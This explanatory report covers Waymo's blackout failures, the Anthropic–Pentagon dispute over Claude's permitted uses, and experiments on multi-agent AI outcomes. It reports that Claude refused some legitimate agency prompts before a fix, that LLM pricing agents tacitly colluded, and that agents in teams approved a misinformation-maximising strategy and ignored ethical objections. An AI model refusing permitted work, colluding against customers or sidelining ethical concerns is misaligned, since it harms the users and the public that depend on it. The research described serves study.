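The main peer-reviewed evidence is a 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), another comparison of driverless and human crashes, summarises the results. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly. An earlier study by Kusano's team, over 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury and a 55% lower rate of crashes reported to the police.

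Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues used insurance claims instead of relying on police reports. Their later analysis covers 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

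These studies are not independent of Waymo. Kusano and his co-authors work for the company, and three of them also worked on the insurance research, which Waymo did with the insurer Swiss Re. But Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check at least that part of the evidence.

American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles are too few for a reliable comparison of fatal accident rates. The studies are also weak evidence about safety on freeways, where Waymo only began carrying passengers in 2025.

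Critics often quote total crashes rather than crashes per mile. Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes that California had recorded for 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Without the miles driven, this mostly shows that Waymo has most of the cars. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year while its crash rate per mile fell. Whether the extra crashes made the city more dangerous depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips.

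There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, at least on ordinary streets. That evidence doesn't cover the harm of 20 December, because it comes from counting crashes. A car stopped at an intersection with its hazard lights on hasn't crashed, even if it is blocking an ambulance that a patient is waiting for.

### Who could set conditions, and who bore the cost

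| Organisation | Power over the fleet | Cost on 20 December |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Software, remote staff, number of cars, decision to suspend | Lost rides until the next day |
| PG&E | None, though its forecasts influenced Waymo | A fire at its substation |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permits to drive on public roads | No direct cost |
| CPUC | Permits to carry paying passengers, reporting rules | No direct cost |
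| SFMTA | None | Blocked Muni vehicles, staff time |
| Fire department | Could move individual cars | Three obstructed responses |
| Police | Could move individual cars | Time spent directing traffic |
| City emergency dispatchers | Could only call the hotline | More than two and a half hours of calls |

CPUC (2026) explains that the DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, while the CPUC sets the conditions for carrying passengers. Together, the two state agencies could stop a company from operating. In 2023, regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise eventually closed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). City officials had no such power. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, told his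 colleagues that the city "cannot regulate Waymo or any other autonomous vehicle company".

San Francisco had been warning the state about robotaxis for years before the power cut. The city's Municipal Transportation Agency formally protested Waymo's permit to the California Public Utilities Commission, though it credited the company with seeking the city's advice and addressing several of its concerns (SFMTA, 2023). The city's transport and fire chiefs also objected to the expansion of robotaxi services, but the commission approved it.

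Robotaxis continued to get in firefighters' way. Firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during an emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, but the company acted only after the mayor sent a text.

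Complaints alone seem to have given Waymo too little reason to prepare in the six months between that failure and the power cut. Most of the harm from a slow hotline falls on the city and on people waiting for help, so it is an externality. SFMTA reports that companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit decision, when the city's objections could still hurt them.

### Goals that pull in different directions

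If Waymo replaces human drivers and its crash record holds, fewer people will be injured on ordinary days. The fire department is more concerned about emergencies, when a stationary car can hold up many people at once. A larger fleet could reduce everyday injuries but make emergencies harder to manage. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of cars might block roads that ambulances and evacuees need.

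If the cars ask for confirmation less often, they block fewer intersections, but a few may cross when they shouldn't. Nobody outside Waymo can judge whether this tradeoff is worthwhile without knowing how often an assistant tells a car not to go. Muni passengers' interests also matter, since a car that stops in front of a full bus delays many more people than it carries.

Robotaxis also raise concerns about drivers' jobs. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a driver who had worked for Uber and Lyft for 12 years said she now drives 12 hours a day to make ends meet, and blamed driverless cars for falling fares. Her account alone can't establish the cause, but the concern is widespread, and unions dominated the public comments at the March hearing. Theresa Rutherford, president of one union local, said that drivers who had created the industry now faced replacement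 by machines.

Better software would not help these drivers, and could hurt them by winning Waymo more customers. Removing the cars might protect their incomes, but it could also lead to more injuries on the road. The supervisors tried to keep jobs out of the hearing, which made it easier to discuss the power cut but left unresolved how to weigh drivers' incomes against road safety.

### What changed in 2026

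Waymo changed its software and its operations. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests. An alert warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo also gave hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

Waymo was less willing to provide information. On 9 January its representative refused to tell the CPUC how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company released the number voluntarily. At the hearing it said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but it wouldn't give the ratio of assistants to cars, which in the queue example determines when the cars start to block the streets.

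The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and local officials can order cars out of an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. The DMV had been drafting rules before the power cut, so the power cut wasn't their only cause, but the rules give the city a direct power over the cars that it lacked in December.

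According to CDLLife, the DMV can now also restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. In the queue example, a limit of 200 cars in the dark area would prevent the long waits without any change to the software. The limit is difficult to choose because one low enough for an earthquake would remove many useful cars on all other days.

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. Driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes, even though the city had marked an area in advance to manage traffic. Muni shuttle buses got stuck in the same jam, and removing some of the cars took three to four hours because tow trucks couldn't reach them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. A hotline that answers within 30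 seconds does little to help when nobody can reach the car. Mayor Lurie asked the state to make companies share live data with the city and prove through testing that their cars can handle large events.

On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the incidents had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective work by the company. The cars' own behaviour was clearly at fault here, since a car that drives into a construction zone is dangerous even if it is the only robotaxi in the state. The DMV will not reconsider the ban until Waymo shows that its cars can recognise such zones.

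A week later, robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused more traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The update for dark traffic lights did not address flooding. In February, the city had asked the CPUC for broader measures: emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises with local agencies to test them. Waymo had told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address in that proceeding, because the company had already identified its own improvements.

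## The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department over permitted uses

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that attack without human involvement). The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

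The two sides went to court, so many of their emails and memos are public. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. An appeals court in Washington later ruled for the department in a parallel case and interpreted the government's motives differently.

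### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded the two disputed uses. The department seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

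In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

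Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had different reasons for each exclusion. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

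Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them, and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

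Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal "safety theater". He was criticising a rival, and Judge Lin had no reason to examine OpenAI's terms. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause, though that wouldn't necessarily stop it from adding its own technical safeguards.

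### The blacklist

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the defence department six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

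Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page analysis by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it had turned hostile in the press. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. But on 4 March he emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

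The department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Judge Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

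### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. Challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

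Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. Its judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

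The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin held that a company arguing openly about contract terms doesn't fit that description. FASCSA refers to "any person", and the majority in Washington held that it requires no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that FASCSA did require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

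The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The majority in Washington concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. The timing supports this, since Hegseth issued his ultimatum demanding the clause two days before Amodei's statement. But Hegseth also attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael's memo counted the company's dealings with the press as part of the risk, which supports Lin's view. The government may have had both motives.

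The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe reports that the majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. Lin describes what appears to be the same episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025. The model declined some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

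The worry is reasonable, because a model that refuses orders in combat could get people killed. But any developer's model might refuse orders, and the obvious precaution is to test each one before using it. Testing may still miss a rare refusal, or a change that a developer has deliberately hidden. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had hidden anything or planned to.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

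On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

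For now, Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the government-wide ban and the designation she struck down, but the department can use FASCSA to keep Claude out of its own contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat that exclusion as in force.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department didn't use Claude for "war activities", Freedom Bunker reports. He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much wider exclusions than the two in the court record. Other parts of the government have meanwhile worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws. Michael has called that "a separate national security moment".

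### Six places to limit a use

Anthropic and the department argued mostly about a contract, which is one of at least six places where people can limit what the military does with a model.

| Place | Who can change the limit | Who can check compliance on a classified system |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anthropic, by training a new model | The department and its cloud providers, by testing |
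| Usage policy | Anthropic, if the customer accepts the change | The department and its contractors |
| Contract | Both parties together | The department and its contractors, or a judge if somebody sues |
| Technical access | The department and its cloud providers, once they have the model | The department and its cloud providers |
| The department's own rules | The secretary | The department's officials, and Congress if they inform it |
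| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress and the courts, if they learn of the use |

Trained refusals work badly for mass surveillance. An analyst's request that Claude match a phone number to a home address may be ordinary police work, but it is mass surveillance when a program sends the same request about 300,000 Americans. A model that receives one request at a time can't distinguish these cases, though an agent that runs the whole search could. For weapons, a model that suggests a target may not have information about whether its answer goes to an officer or straight to a missile. Revising the written principles that Anthropic trains Claude on would not supply this missing information.

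Anthropic can't monitor how the department uses Claude. On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. The company also can't see the department's prompts, or change the model or shut it down after delivery. These facts come from declarations by Anthropic's own staff, but Judge Lin accepted them because the government offered no evidence against them. Anthropic still has technical control only over the next model, which the department can test and decline to install.

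The usage policy and the contract are therefore promises. If the department secretly broke them, Anthropic would probably find out only through a leak or a worried contractor. Hegseth's talk of a "veto" seems exaggerated, since Anthropic can't block uses it doesn't know about.

But keeping the promise might still delay a commander. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. San Francisco's dispatchers spent much of the power cut on hold with Waymo, and a similar wait could be dangerous in combat. Michael's account is the best evidence for the department's complaint, though Lin found nothing else to suggest that Anthropic wanted a say in operations.

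The department can change its own rules quickly. Hegseth rewrote its contracting terms with one memo in January. Officials may also fail to follow the rules. Under the regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk from Anthropic, but Michael did it instead.

Statutes are harder to change, but somebody has to enforce them. The law in Lin's case required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. He sent six committees identical letters that discussed none, and Congress didn't ask for more. Lin held the omission against the government. In the other case, the majority agreed that the department had skipped steps FASCSA required before the exclusion, but called the error harmless. Both courts knew what had happened because the dispute was public, whereas a judge would be unlikely to hear of a secret surveillance programme.

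### The same behaviour under different authority

In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The department also did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic wanted to rule out nearly the same uses. The two sides could have trained a version of Claude that declined both, tested it together and installed it.

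Anthropic and the department would still have disagreed about who could change the arrangement. Parnell described what the department wanted in February, which could later change. He called mass surveillance illegal but said only that the department didn't want the weapons. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the department could start using Claude for such weapons whenever it wanted to, as long as its lawyers saw no obstacle. Even on surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that the law might allow more surveillance than lawmakers had foreseen.

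Suppose that in 2028 an enemy jams the radio link between drones and their operators, and a general wants the drones to choose their own targets. Under the department's terms, the secretary would decide whether to allow this, within the law, while under Anthropic's terms the general would have to get the company's agreement or use another model. Claude's behaviour up to that day would be the same in both cases.

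Korinek and Balwit's concept of social alignment relies on goals that society broadly shares. In this dispute, the two sides stated nearly the same goals but disagreed about who had the authority to set and revise them. Better training would not resolve that disagreement, though it could affect the strength of Anthropic's arguments. A more reliable Claude would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, which rests on the danger of mistakes. It would do little to weaken the case against surveillance, and might strengthen it, because a better model would be more effective at spying on people.

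### Who should decide

Trump and Hegseth think the elected government should decide every lawful military use. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". One argument for this view is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A more practical argument is that if five suppliers each imposed their own exclusions, officers would need to know which model they were using before they knew what they could do with it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

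This rule works the same way whoever supplies the model. But the next administration would inherit the same freedom and appoint its own lawyers to say what is lawful, and people who trust Hegseth with that power may not trust a secretary from the other party. Voters also can't punish a government for a classified programme they have never heard of. Even if the government should decide which uses to allow, that doesn't entitle it to blacklist a company that disagrees. Lin stressed that the department was free to stop buying Claude.

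Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse uses it judges unsafe or wrong. The case is strongest on safety, since a developer may know about faults in its model that the department doesn't. But the department can test claims about such faults itself, and those claims should carry less weight as models improve. A refusal on moral grounds doesn't depend on the model's quality, but it gives a private company influence over public policy.

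A contractual exclusion can survive a change of government for as long as the contract lasts, which may be why it appeals to people who fear what a later president might do. But it doesn't bind a new supplier. The department had a deal with OpenAI within hours, so Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of some uses without preventing them. Another supplier might also set very different conditions. For example, an owner who opposed an American alliance might bar the military from using the model to defend that ally. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to set conditions would have to explain why this owner lacks the same right. Anthropic could change too, especially now that it has public shareholders.

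The third possibility is for Congress to decide. A statute on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons could bind every supplier. It would also bind a new administration until Congress changed it, normally by a public vote. Legislators can also hear from people whom neither a company nor the military represents. Congress can update existing law if Amodei is right that it didn't anticipate AI surveillance.

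Congress is slow, and until it acts somebody has to decide what the military may do with AI. Congress would also have to word any law carefully, given how much depended on the phrases "an adversary" and "any person". If it banned "mass" surveillance, it would need to specify whether 300,000 separate searches count, and inspectors with the right clearances would need to see the logs. Congress might also permit uses that Anthropic refuses.

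The company would then face the same choice. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei offered to help the department leave. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have taken that choice away, but he didn't carry out the threat. The harder questions are whether a company may sell to the military on conditions, and what the government may do to a company that insists on them. A law about surveillance and weapons would leave both questions open unless Congress also addressed them.

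## Experiments in which useful systems produce bad collective results

Researchers can run a simulated market dozens of times, change one sentence of the instructions and compare the results, whereas nobody can repeat San Francisco's power cut with different software in the cars. Several groups have run experiments like this with AI agents that each serve their users well.

### Two sellers and their pricing agents

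Imagine two online shops that sell similar kettles, which cost each shop $20. Each owner has an AI agent that sets the price every morning at $30 or $40. The owners have never met, and the agents can't communicate. Each agent's only instruction is to earn its owner as much as possible over the long run. The table gives the daily profits.

| | Shop B charges $40 | Shop B charges $30 |
|---|---|---|
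| Shop A charges $40 | A earns $1,000, B earns $1,000 | A earns $200, B earns $1,100 |
| Shop A charges $30 | A earns $1,100, B earns $200 | A earns $600, B earns $600 |

If the shops opened for only one day, each agent should charge $30, because that earns more whatever the other shop does ($1,100 instead of $1,000, or $600 instead of $200).

Over many days the calculation changes. Suppose each agent starts at $40 and then copies the price the other shop charged the day before. An agent that cuts its price to $30 gains $100 on the first day. From the second day the other shop charges $30 too, and both earn $600 a day instead of $1,000. If the agent goes back to $40, it earns only $200 that day, because its rival is still copying the cut. Gaining $100 once and losing $400 every day afterwards makes sense only for an owner who values a dollar tomorrow at less than 20 cents today, so both agents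 stay at $40.

At $40, the shops together sell 100 kettles a day, compared with 120 at $30, so each day 100 customers pay $10 extra and 20 go without. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. Training the agents to serve their owners more faithfully wouldn't help the customers, since $40 is already the best price for the owners.

### What language models charged

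Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would behave this way. Two firms each sold one product that cost $1 to make, and a separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price. With p₁ and p₂ for the prices, the first firm's sales were:

units sold = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither firm. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. Under this formula it is about $1.47, and each firm sells 47 units and earns $22. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92, and each firm would sell 37 units and earn $34.

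Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent received its costs, the prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It didn't receive the demand formula or learn that its competitor was a computer, and nothing in its instructions suggested collusion.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running each 21 times with the same model and market. In both, they told the agent that its top priority was long-run profit. They added in the first that it shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and reminded it in the second that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

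Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder about undercutting didn't give the model new information, because agents with the first prompt also answered correctly when the researchers asked them about undercutting.

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because such sentences were so rare, Fish and colleagues tested their effect directly. When they reset runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged substantially more. This shows that such sentences can raise prices, but not how much of the original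 increase they caused. The agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds.

### Later models

Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.2 in a later version of their paper. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the comparison of prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices and profits, though they were further from monopoly levels than GPT-4's.

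Garra then tried to bring prices down. A warning in the prompt helped only partly. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level. In the kettle example, a 20% daily chance of paying $2,000 in damages would cancel the $400 a day that each shop gains from high prices. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect.

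*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied how much the agents valued future profit. Pairs of patient DeepSeek-R1 agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price, and a closed-source model charged 57% more. Pairs of short-sighted agents charged less than the competitive price. Mixing different kinds of agents weakened the collusion, though a difference in model size alone did little. Telling the agents not to collude lowered prices almost to cost, a much stronger effect than Garra's warning had. So a prompt can stop collusion, but its effect seems to depend on the wording, the model or the market. Owners also have little reason to write a prompt that gives up nearly all their profit.

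Agents can also raise prices by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different products without communicating. The paper proposes public rules as a remedy.

### Fishing from the same lake

High kettle prices hurt customers but benefit the shops, whereas in other experiments the agents harm themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a resource that can run out. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent decides how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The game lasts 12 months unless the fish run out.

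If everyone catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills, so each agent can catch 120 tons over the year. Suppose they take 12 tons each instead:

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tons | 60 tons | 40 tons | 80 tons |
| 2 | 80 tons | 60 tons | 20 tons | 40 tons |
| 3 | 40 tons | 40 tons | 0 tons | 0 tons |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons.

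Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and reports that agents do better when they explicitly consider the future. This suggests that better models would help, since an agent that wants a large catch over the year should be able to work out that 12 tons is too much. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents first reason about who else is using the lake and whether each catch leaves less for the others. All five then choose 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it.

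*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and some capable models failed to coordinate even when they gave up nothing by doing so. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every agent in a team the same underlying model and varies the relationships between them, to separate ability from other influences.

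*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the agents make laws for their lake. They discuss laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can punish large catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the hardest version, the lake can't feed all five agents. They wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, but voted them down. The agents understood the problem and still didn't solve it, though it's debatable whether refusing to expel anyone is a fault.

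Patience can prevent overfishing in the lake, because overfishing hurts the agents themselves, but it keeps kettle prices high, because high prices hurt the customers instead.

### One agent or a whole organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents working together for one client, unlike the pricing agents, which worked for competitors. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

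The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to one agent working alone and to a team of agents built on the same model. In ten tasks, the team was a consultancy with managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other. Its clients wanted help with goals such as selling painkillers or increasing a bank's profits. The researchers based each of these tasks on a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the lone agent the list of roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender, where false articles attracted more views, and a hospital system, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

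Another language model graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles adapted from the written constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than lone agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the ethics gap arose because lone agents refused more tasks, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On the task of growing a social network, for example, lone agents averaged 6.53 on ethics and teams 3.41.

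People who rated 74 of the proposals without seeing the model's grades also found the teams less ethical than the lone agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the lone agents 0.72 and the teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller difference than in the model's grades, which were 0.85 and 0.42.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, dividing up the work gave many agents tasks too narrow to raise ethical questions. An agent that only had to project a bank's revenue rarely considered who would be refused a loan. Second, objections didn't spread. Agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news project, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

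Companies make similar mistakes when staff see only their own part of a project. A deployer could redesign the team, for example by letting one objection stop a proposal, but Shen and colleagues found that adding reviews alone did not close the gap. Varying the consultancy's size and structure across 90 versions also made little difference.

A newer model helped much more. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than lone agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

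| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Hospital system | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. On the news task it stayed the same, but both the lone agent and the team scored 0.213 higher with Opus 4.5. A team using Opus 4.5 therefore recommended less misinformation than a lone agent using the older model. Changing the model improved the teams' behaviour without any change to how the teams worked.

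The pattern also varies between developers. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but the two OpenAI models didn't. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists in some realistic cases, and their results support that claim well.

### When acceptable requests overload an agency

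Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, make the argument about public institutions. They assume that AI systems are aligned with their users' intentions and with human values, and ask what could still go wrong. They describe a mechanism and give examples, but ran no experiment of their own to measure the effect.

One example is an agency that has to read public comments on a proposed rule. Writing a comment used to take an evening, which limited how many the agency received. With AI, it takes very little effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the result as a congestion game, in which people compete for a shared resource, here officials' attention, that gets worse as more of them use it.

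Suppose an agency's staff can read 1,000 comments, and ten groups each send 100, so the staff read them all. Then one group uses AI to send 1,000, and the staff read a random 1,000 of the 1,900 they receive. That group's share of the comments read rises from 10% to about 53%. If the other nine groups do the same, each group's share returns to 10%, but the staff now read only a tenth of the comments they receive. There may be nothing wrong with any single comment, as with the tenants' complaints to the housing tribunal.

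People can overwhelm a public agency without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. An overwhelmed agency could use AI to sort its mail, but a biased filter would silence some groups. It could also charge a fee or require a complicated form, but these would be hardest for people with little money or time.

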